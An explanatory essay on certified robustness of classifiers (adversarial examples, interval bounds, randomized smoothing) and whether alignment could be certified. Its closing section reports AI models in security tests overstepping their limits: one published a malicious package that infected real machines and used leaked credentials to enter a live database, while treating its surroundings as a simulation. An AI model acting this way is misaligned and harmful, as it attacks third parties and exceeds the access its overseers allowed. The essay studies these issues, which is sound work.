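# What certified robustness implies for the possibility of certifying alignment

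## Testing, certificates and threat models

Research on certified robustness produces mathematical proofs about how a machine-learning model responds when someone alters its input. The model is usually an image classifier, which gives a picture a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". The proof shows that no alteration smaller than a stated size will change the label of a given picture. Researchers began this work after learning in 2013 that classifiers with excellent test scores would mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to see.

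AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend, is much broader than labelling pictures. But both raise the question of what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried, which ordinary testing only partly answers. Some researchers therefore take the robustness proofs as a sign that proofs of alignment are within reach, while others think they show why such proofs are not achievable. Both sides use terms developed for classifiers, which are easiest to learn in that setting.

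### Adversarial examples

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, until the network gives the right label for most of a large collection of examples. Engineers then measure the network's accuracy on a test set, made up of examples from the same source that were not used in training. A network that mislabels 2% of ten thousand test pictures will probably mislabel about 2% of the next ten thousand, as long as those also come from the same source.

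Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for errors in a different way. Many of their experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of pictures of handwritten digits, each made up of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. One of their networks had a test error of 1.64%. They took digits from the training set and searched for the smallest change to each that would make this network mislabel it, requiring only that every brightness value stay between 0 and 1. The search succeeded every time, reducing the network's accuracy to zero with an average change of about 0.058 per pixel. A person can still read the altered digits without trouble. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input designed to make a model err, often by a change too small for a person to notice.

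Szegedy and colleagues also tried random noise. Noise of strength 0.1, well above the 0.058 that the search had needed, caused the same network no errors, and noise of strength 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The network was fragile in particular directions that random noise almost never takes. Alterations made to fool one network often fooled others too. They split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then altered digits to fool a network from one half, scaled the alterations up to strength 0.1, and gave the digits to a network from the other half, which got 43% wrong. Random noise of the same strength caused an error rate of 2.7%.

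High test accuracy had not ruled this out because a test score is an average over naturally occurring pictures, and digits with a carefully computed pattern of tiny changes do not occur naturally. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples have an extremely low probability yet lie close to virtually every ordinary picture, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They offered this as a possible explanation and admitted that they did not understand it deeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) were blunter about the test scores in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they called the classifiers "a Potemkin village" that holds up only on natural data.

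Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a cause, which is that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. In a simple additive model, the score is the sum of each pixel multiplied by a weight. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, so that every change increases the score. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In their simplest demonstration, the attack raised an additive model's error rate at telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

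Deep networks are not simply additive, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work, and a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to make a large classifier mislabel a photograph. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this explanation. It tested the central assumption, that a network behaves additively between a picture and its adversarial counterpart, and reports significantly more departure from additivity in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, still describe a full understanding as out of reach. A proof that a region contains no adversarial example holds whatever the cause of adversarial examples, so the dispute matters less for certification.

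Adversarial examples also exist for text and speech. Mangal and colleagues collect cases in which replacing words with synonyms reverses a program's judgement of whether a review is favourable, and in which an inaudible change to a recording makes a speech recogniser transcribe "What is the time?" as "Cancel my meeting". They also include chatbots that give harmful answers when an attacker adds a string of gibberish to the end of the request. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that newer networks still have the problem. The paper concerns the type of network long standard for images.

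### Local robustness and the threat model

To prove that a network has no such weakness, one first has to define the absence of it. Mangal and colleagues give the standard definition. Write F for the classifier and x for a particular input. Then F is ε-locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, which the researcher chooses. A common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 independently. Another, the ℓ2 norm, is straight-line distance. The inputs x′ that satisfy the condition make up the perturbation ball around x. Even if pixels are limited to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST digit contains more than 10^1000 images, which is too many to check one at a time.

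The definition requires F to give the same label throughout the ball, but that label need not be correct. A program that labels every picture a panda is perfectly robust. The definition is also local, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not apply to the next photograph, which needs its own proof.

The choice of distance and of ε is part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or a specific one; someone defending a malware detector cares much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about the model and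 its defences. ε limits the attacker's capabilities by setting how far they may change an input.

Without such limits, calling a model robust means little. An attacker with no restrictions could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim with no threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. They add that a claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of size 1.5 is not refuted by an attack that obeys some other limit, however easily that attack fools the model. Such an attack may still show that the claim was of little use.

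The same discipline applies to newer systems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that senses and acts in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models. An attacker who hides a trigger in the training data needs different abilities from one who puts a printed patch in front of the camera, and their success rates measure different risks.

### A passed test and a certificate

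A test checks a property only on the inputs someone tried, while a certificate is a proof that the property holds for every input in a defined set. Some certificates replace the proof with a bound that holds at a stated confidence. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and calculates the bound from how often the results agree. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that an engineer who finds n failures knows there are at least n, but security requires knowing that there are at most n, which no amount of ordinary testing can establish.

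Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so in practice they cannot distinguish this system from one that never fails. That failure rate would be acceptable in most uses, but an attacker can search for the inputs that cause failures instead of picking inputs at random.

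Researchers routinely test with attacks instead of random inputs, which helps a lot but can still miss failures. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example involving a small, seemingly robust network and a picture of an eight, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1. A strong attack called projected gradient descent moved the picture step by step toward a wrong label while staying within that limit. After 200 steps, with ten random restarts, the network still labelled the worst picture found as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limit found a picture that the network labelled a two, so the network was not robust at that point even though it had withstood the attack.

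Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, supplied one of the first certificates that researchers could compute efficiently and train a network to satisfy. Their MNIST network had an error of 4.2% on unaltered test digits, and they proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can push the error above 35%. The network therefore had a certified accuracy of at least 65%, meaning the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. An error of 35% is high for reading digits, but an upper limit that covers attacks nobody has invented yet was new. The actual worst-case error might be well below 35%, and the proof does not show how far below.

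### Specification, soundness and completeness

Verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, requires an exact statement of what is to be proved, called a specification. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes each specification as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy the precondition, the outputs must satisfy the postcondition. For local robustness, the precondition is that x′ lies within ε of x, and the postcondition is that the label has not changed. Other properties fit the same form. For a network that steers aircraft away from collisions, the precondition might describe a slow intruder more than 55,947 feet away, and the postcondition might limit the score that the network assigns to doing nothing.

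Many of the things people want from a program cannot be defined mathematically. Albarghouthi recalls that Alan Turing was able to prove a program correct in 1949 because it computed the factorial, which has a mathematical definition. People train networks for tasks such as recognising a cat because nobody can write down a definition of the task. Robustness can be defined without saying what a cat is, since it requires only that the network give the same answer for nearby pictures.

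Writing a specification and proving that a system meets it are separate tasks, and either can go wrong without the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, covers them in separate sections of its chapter on developing trustworthy systems, with specification and validation under "Defining the system's purpose" and verification under "Assessing if the system works as specified".

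A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete. *Verifying Robustness* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, explains what a user can conclude in each case. If the verifier is sound and complete, the user can trust both its certificates and its refusals. If it is sound but incomplete, a certificate still proves that the system has the property, but a system that is refused may have it too. If the verifier is unsound, a certificate may be false.

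A verifier used for safety has to be sound, but researchers usually give up completeness, because verifiers with both properties tend to need impractical amounts of computation on large networks.

### A worked example

With interval arithmetic, a verifier can make a claim about infinitely many inputs using a few sums. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in the network instead of a single number. Gowal and colleagues apply this method to a neural network layer by layer and call it interval bound propagation.

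Take a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

score = 2·h1 − h2

ReLU is a standard neural network function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A positive score means class A. Here h1 and h2 are both 0.5, so the score is 0.5 and the label is A.

If an attacker can move each input by up to ε, x1 lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x2 between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is at its lowest and x2 at its highest, which gives 0.5 − 2ε. By the same reasoning, it is at most 0.5 + 2ε. The quantity x1 + x2 − 1 has the same limits. ReLU never turns a larger input into a smaller output, so Albarghouthi's rule applies it to each limit separately. If ε is at most 0.25, both limits are at or above zero and ReLU leaves them unchanged,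 so h1 and h2 each lie between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε.

For the lowest possible score, take the lowest h1 and the highest h2:

2·(0.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) = 0.5 − 6ε.

Gowal and colleagues get the same result faster by tracking each interval's midpoint and half-width. They pass the midpoints through a layer's weights as usual, and the half-widths through the same weights with the minus signs removed. Here the half-width grows from ε to 2ε at the first layer and then to 2·2ε + 1·2ε = 6ε at the score.

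This network is small enough that we can also work out the exact answer for comparison. As long as both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, the score is 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to x1 − 3·x2 + 1. Its minimum over the ball is 0.5 − 4ε, at x1 = 1 − ε and x2 = 0.5 + ε.

| ε | Interval lower bound (0.5 − 6ε) | True minimum (0.5 − 4ε) | Verifier's result | Is the network robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
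| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Certificate | Yes |
| 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.1 | No certificate | Yes |
| 0.15 | −0.4 | −0.1 | No certificate | No |

At ε = 0.05 the lower bound is positive, which proves that the network assigns every input in the ball to class A. At ε = 0.1 the label still cannot change, but the bound is negative, so the verifier cannot issue a certificate. The verifier is sound but incomplete. At ε = 0.15 the network does fail, because the score is −0.1 at x1 = 0.85 and x2 = 0.65. A user who saw only the verifier's output could not tell which of the two refusals reflected a real failure.

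Testing also does badly at ε = 0.15. The inputs with a negative score fill one corner of the ball, 1/54 of its area, and ten inputs picked at random from the ball would all miss it about 83% of the time. This example has only two input dimensions, while an MNIST digit has 784, one for each pixel.

The gap between 6ε and 4ε arises because the verifier set x1 to 1 − ε to get the lowest h1 and to 1 + ε to get the highest h2, though no single input has both values. Albarghouthi describes intervals as non-relational, meaning that they bound each quantity separately and lose the connection between quantities that depend on the same input. Other methods keep that connection. The zonotope method, for example, writes x1 as 1 + ε·e1 and x2 as 0.5 + ε·e2, where e1 and e2 can be anything from −1 to 1, and carries those two symbols through the network. The score comes out as 0.5 + ε·e1 − 3ε·e2, whose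 minimum is 0.5 − 4ε, the exact value. The bound is exact here because both ReLUs stay active over the whole ball. When a ReLU's input interval straddles zero, the zonotope method also has to approximate.

The cruder method is often useless on large networks trained in the ordinary way, because the slack builds up from layer to layer. But Gowal and colleagues found that including the interval bound in the quantity that training minimises made the bound fairly tight. Their best MNIST network had a verified error of 2.23% at ε = 0.1, compared with the 35% that Raghunathan and colleagues had reached earlier the same year. Gowal and colleagues took their final figures from a slower, complete solver and counted any picture that it could not settle as an error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the verified error was still 67.96% with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

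### From robustness to alignment

For certification, alignment means that a system acts as the people responsible for it intend, including in situations nobody tested. This definition is based on behaviour, but many writers define alignment by goals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want, and misaligned if it is not.

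A program's behaviour can be a poor guide to its goal. A medical assistant program may have the sole goal of helping patients and still order the wrong drug because it misread a chart. A program with a quite different goal may behave impeccably as long as doing so serves that goal, and people who watch it during that time will find nothing wrong.

Behaviour is a better starting point than goals for a comparison with certified robustness, because the specifications that Albarghouthi describes cover a network's inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. A system's goals would make no difference to whether it acts well if a certificate covered every situation the system will ever meet, but they may determine what it does in situations the certificate leaves out.

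Researchers currently look for misalignment mostly by testing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the usual method, in which researchers give a model a goal and some tools, introduce a conflicting instruction or a threat of shutdown, and watch what it does. The results cover only the scenarios the researchers thought to stage. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 calls the difference between benchmark results and real-world risk the "evaluation gap".

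Certified robustness closes that kind of gap for one narrow property by proving a claim about every input in a set instead of testing a sample. Can anyone do the same for alignment, or did the method succeed only because people know how to define robustness precisely?

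## The case that certificates answer the objection to testing

Someone who doubts that anyone could certify alignment can begin with the limits of testing. The same argument applies to image classifiers:

1. Testers can try only a finite number of inputs.
2. A system may behave differently on inputs that nobody has tried.
3. Passing every test therefore does not prove that the system behaves well on all inputs.
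4. Trying inputs is the only way to find out how a trained network behaves.
5. Therefore nobody can certify how a network will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

The first three steps are familiar from ordinary software. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Step 2 needs a qualification, because statistical learning theory can put a limit on the error rate for new inputs from the same source as the test set. Goodfellow and Papernot add that these limits are often too conservative for engineers to use. The limits also don't apply to an attacker's inputs, or to the situations that an AI system meets when people put it to a new use, because these come from a different source.

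The case for certificates is that step 4, which moves from "tests cannot prove this" to "nothing can", is false. The step can seem plausible for a network with millions of weights because nobody can look at the weights and see what the network will do.

### Upper and lower limits on failure

A classifier's worst-case error for a given threat model is the share of test inputs that a perfect attacker could make it mislabel. Researchers can rarely compute this share exactly for a large network, but they can narrow it down with upper and lower bounds.

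Attacks give a lower limit. If the best known attack makes a network mislabel 20% of the test pictures, the worst-case error is at least 20%, and a better attack might show next month that it is 60%. Certificates give an upper limit, such as the 35% that Raghunathan and colleagues proved for their MNIST network. In one line:

error under the best known attack ≤ worst-case error ≤ 100% − certified accuracy

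Goodfellow and Papernot's complaint was that testing supplies only the left-hand figure, when security depends on having something like the right-hand one.

The left-hand figure, the error an attack finds, has misled people before. Raghunathan and colleagues mention defensive distillation, which trains a second network to copy the softened outputs of a first, and an early form of training on adversarial examples from a fast one-step attack. Both defences looked successful until researchers tried stronger attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues also point out that training against an attack can lower this error by making the attack miss weaknesses that remain in the network. By contrast, a loose upper limit makes the network appear worse than it is, so training tends to move away from parameter settings where the limit is loose.

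Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates can end the contest between attackers and defenders, and they prove a precise version of this claim. Suppose that natural pictures with different true labels are always at least 2ε apart, and that altering a natural picture by up to ε never changes its true label. Then a classifier's accuracy against any attacker limited to ε is at least its certified accuracy. This is because, if a picture has the correct label and a certificate, the classifier gives every altered version within ε the same label, and by assumption that label is still correct.

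A certificate ends the contest between attackers and defenders only under its stated limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions. That is a fair warning about how people promote certificates, but it doesn't affect the theorem. Within the threat model, there is still an upper limit on the attacker's success, which no amount of attacking the network could have established.

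### Randomized smoothing step by step

Interval bound propagation, the method in the worked example above, computes its upper limit by following a network's arithmetic from layer to layer. Randomized smoothing needs no access to that arithmetic. It runs the network on a finite number of inputs, as a tester would, yet it produces a claim about infinitely many inputs, so it is harder to reconcile with step 4.

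The method starts from any classifier f and builds a new classifier g. To label an input x, add random Gaussian noise of strength σ to every value in x and see what label f gives. Over all possible noise, some label A comes up most often, and that is g's label for x. Write pA for the probability that f gives label A to a noisy copy, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Earlier researchers had proved that g resists small changes, but with looser limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives label A to every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

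R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28. So for σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget could change a thousand values by about 5 of the 255 brightness steps each, or a single value by about 163 steps. A photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, has about 150,000 colour values at the usual resolution, and noise of strength 0.5 moves it a distance of roughly 194, some 300 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the attacker's change.

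The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. The noisy copies of x form a cloud. If an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud moves with it, but for a small δ the old and new clouds overlap heavily. We know only that f gives label A to 90% of the old cloud, and we need to find how low that share could be in the new one.

The share of A in the new cloud is lowest when f places the 10% that it labels B where the new cloud is densest compared with the old one, which is on the far side in the direction of the move. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and labels everything beyond it B. For this f, the share of A in the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the distance moved and Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Every other f that starts at 90% gives A at least this share.

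| Distance moved (σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9) | Lowest possible share of label A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

As long as A's share stays above 50%, A is still the majority label and g's answer cannot change. The worst-case f could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

### How a finite sample supports an infinite claim

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network because there are infinitely many noise patterns, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label comes up. From the count they calculate a lower limit for pA, which has at most a 0.001 chance (α) of being too high, and they assign all the remaining probability to pB. If the lower limit is not above one half, they issue no certificate.

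If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on pA is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.63, only slightly less than if pA were known exactly. Sampling matters more when nearly all the copies agree. When all 100,000 agree, we can conclude only that pA is at least α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ, even if f gives label A to every possible image. A million unanimous copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

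For f, 100,000 runs would not justify claims about inputs that nobody ran. Someone who tried f on 100,000 noisy copies of an input and saw no errors would learn only that errors are rare among such copies. Adversarial examples for f could still lie close to that input, in directions that random noise almost never takes.

The claim concerns g, and the averaging in g limits how fast its output can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limits of this kind, derives the radius from this limit. Φ⁻¹ converts the share of noisy copies that get label A into a score. Whatever f is, this score can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance that the input moves, or 2 per unit at σ = 0.5. If the score starts at 1.28, the input must therefore move at least 0.64 before the score reaches zero, where the label could change.

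So the sampling only has to measure one number at one input, and the theorem covers the rest of the ball. The limit on g's rate of change comes from the designers' decision to average over noise, not from testing. The averaging may leave f as fragile as before.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a similar limit into the network itself, in which no layer moves two inputs farther apart. The top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2, is then a certified radius. Calculating this radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is not probabilistic.

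Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable where security is critical because it has a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate, and they say that reducing this chance takes many more samples. Smoothing can never bring the chance to zero, but Cohen and colleagues' formula suggests that it can be made much smaller with only a modest reduction in the certifiable radius. With the same 100,000 samples, cutting the chance (α) from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

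A user who relies on a certificate also relies on the program that issued it, and that program may implement the mathematics incorrectly. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers found exploitable errors in a published certifier for networks with a built-in limit. The certifier passed one model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded. Such errors often come from a procedure that approaches a layer's true rate of change from below. If it stops early, its estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large. Methods that approach from above avoid this error, so the problem is one of engineering.

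These methods refute step 4 and with it the conclusion that there can be no assurance about untried inputs. People can learn how a network will behave from how they built it as well as from running it. Step 3 still holds, and testing alone cannot provide this assurance. Without the theorem, Cohen and colleagues could conclude nothing from their 100,000 samples about any particular untried input.

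For alignment, this means that "you can only ever test it" is not a sufficient reason to give up on proof. A sceptic needs a further reason, and Goodfellow and Papernot name two limits on what verifiers of classifiers cover. Averaging over noise limits how a classifier's label can differ between neighbouring pictures. An advocate who wants to certify how an AI agent acts in an unfamiliar situation would have to find a comparable built-in limit on the agent's behaviour.

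### What certified accuracy measures

Researchers use certifiers in training, evaluation and deployment, and Mangal and colleagues stress that the guarantee differs between these stages. Certified training, as in Gowal and colleagues' use of interval bounds, makes a network easier to certify later but guarantees nothing by itself. In certified evaluation, researchers run the certifier on a test set to measure certified accuracy. After deployment, the system can run the certifier on each new input and withhold its answer when certification fails.

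Published certified accuracies come from the evaluation stage, so they are estimates from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet pictures. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sample averages, a share measured on 500 pictures lies within about 6 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence. For 10,000 pictures, the margin is about 1.4 points. Raghunathan and colleagues' limit of 35% is therefore proven only for the digits in the MNIST test set and is an estimate for other handwritten digits.

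Part of the objection to testing therefore still applies. Certificates remove the need to sample attacks, but researchers still have to sample pictures to estimate how many will earn a certificate, and the estimate holds only for pictures from the same source. A hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the test set cannot be sure how many of its scans will earn one.

An inference-time check avoids this because it examines each input as it arrives. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the input the system receives passes the check at radius ε. The original input must then lie inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the label the network gives.

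Cullen and colleagues object that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label and cannot show whether an input has already been tampered with. An attacker who goes beyond ε can reach an input that has a wrong label and a valid certificate, and could even use the certified radii to guide the search. This is compatible with Mangal and colleagues' result, which guarantees only that the label won't change if the attacker stays within ε, even if that label is incorrect. The result doesn't settle whether an unchanged label is what people wanted, since certified models can still fail by human judgement.

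The checks also have to be fast. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Methods that only verify a network after training can be even slower. Mangal and colleagues cite a competition in which leading tools needed as much as five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful for networks trained with certification in mind, and they favour networks with a built-in limit, which need only a single run. Even when a check is fast, an attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to make the check fail, leaving the system without a usable answer.

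### The record in 2026

On photographs, certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues' largest network, with two billion weights, labels 57.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for radius 1 reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Smoothing does better at larger radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2, up from the 19% that Cohen and colleagues reached at radius 2 in 2019. The small photographs of CIFAR-10 are easier, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 84.5% at radius 0.25, falling to 40.5% at radius 1. Gains have become small for threat models that limit the change to each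 pixel. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) improves on the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points. The computation needed for certificates is also falling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) demonstrates smoothing certificates on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, proposed a certificate that needs much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

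The built-in approach is hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their central operation, attention, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how fast its output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with such a limit that has been certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Smoothing works with transformers because it doesn't depend on the model's internals, but its certificates for text are modest. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested one on a model that sorts news items into four topics. The model's certified accuracy was 84.7% when an attacker could insert one token (a word or part of a word) and 14.5% when the attacker could insert five.

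Their own proposal reduces the computation smoothing needs, which was 2,000 runs of the network per picture in their main comparison. They replace most of those runs with a simple rule that adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled examples and find the ones it fails to certify. They then choose a threshold at which the rule rarely approves such cases, with a correction for what an attacker could do. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the rule approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Approval took one run instead of 1,950, but both methods needed another 50 runs to find the label.

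The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiments, the rule could approve a prediction that an attacker had changed on at most 5% of inputs. If the rule approves 56% of inputs, these errors could still make up about 9% of its approvals, though the measured error rate was less than half of what the guarantee allows. As with full smoothing, the guarantee covers any change an attacker makes within the radius. But it holds only if ordinary inputs keep coming from the same source as the examples used to set the threshold, and the error rate can exceed 5% for rare kinds of picture. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the rule for jobs that can tolerate some mistakes, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

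## The case that only written-down properties can be certified

Before Cohen and colleagues could calculate a certified radius, somebody had to define "robust" mathematically. A sceptic can accept that proofs cover inputs nobody has tried and still doubt that this helps with alignment, because nobody has defined alignment in a form a verifier could use.

### Complexity and specification

Paul Christiano raised this worry in 2018, while looking for ways to guarantee that an AI system never fails catastrophically. He argued that good average performance is not enough if a single failure could do irreversible damage.

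One approach Christiano considered was adversarial training, in which a second program searches for inputs that lead the model to do something catastrophic, and the model then trains on those inputs. To show its weakness, he supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. At that rate, a year of searching finds 23 failures, and a thousand years of searching finds only ten more. A system in use would meet far more variety than any search could produce, so it would run into failures the search had missed.

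Verification would avoid this problem, and one of his examples was the certificate Raghunathan and colleagues had just published. But he saw two obstacles. The first is complexity, because it is very hard to prove anything about a network that does interesting computation. The second is specification, because it is unclear what anyone should try to prove.

Christiano thought complexity might be manageable if engineers can train the model to make the proof easier, and if the model satisfies the property by a wide margin. He has been right about small classifiers. Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues got much tighter bounds by including the bounds in training. At first sight, specification looked to him like an "unfixable deal-breaker", but he went on to suggest ways around it, such as using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification.

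Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that specification still looked like a deal-breaker unless other methods could help with verification. He pointed out that people's inability to write down a good specification of what they want is one of the main concerns of AI safety. He also objected to how much work verification would take. Verifiers usually assume that they can consult the specification instantly and as often as they like. They can do this for robustness, where they only check whether two labels match, but the nearest thing to a specification of alignment is a person's judgement. If a verifier needed 100,000 judgements, as many as the noisy copies that Cohen and colleagues run for one picture, and each took a minute, one person would need 208 eight-hour days to make them. Those judgements would cover only the cases that the person had seen, so someone would still have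 to extrapolate from them to every other possible input.

Christiano answered that the overhead might be modest if the property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task uses most of its capacity. Shah agreed, so overhead was not a clear obstruction. The objection about extrapolation is harder to dismiss, because a certificate has to cover inputs that nobody has judged.

### Classifiers have the problem too

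Even for pictures, researchers have written down only a convenient part of what they want. The goal is for a classifier to call every picture of a panda a panda, but their verifiers prove only that the label stays constant in a small neighbourhood of one picture.

Goodfellow and Papernot describe two gaps between the property that gets certified and the one that is wanted. First, nobody can list all the pictures around which the label should hold steady, since that would mean imagining every picture anyone will ever take. Second, the neighbourhoods around those pictures are "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". Researchers choose small perturbation balls because people agree that everything inside them shows the same thing. But a panda picture shifted ten pixels to the left can lie far outside the ball and still show a panda. The full region of panda pictures is presumably much larger than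 the ball, with an irregular shape that nobody knows how to write down.

Goodfellow and Papernot conclude that fully verifying a model would first require defining the set of legal inputs, meaning all those it ought to classify correctly. Researchers obtained certificates by replacing correctness on all these inputs with a related property that can be written in one line. This replacement is reasonable for images because human judgement stays the same within a small enough ball around an image. Certifying alignment would need a similar replacement, which may not exist for alignment failures.

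### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

Some recent failures allow us to check this in detail. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look and stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

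The incident that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found a document indicating that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. To get the email address it needed for a PyPI account, it looked for phone numbers and for cryptocurrency to pay for them, before finding a disposable email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real machines installed the malware, all of them probably run by security firms that scan new packages. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security firm's live database. Throughout, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

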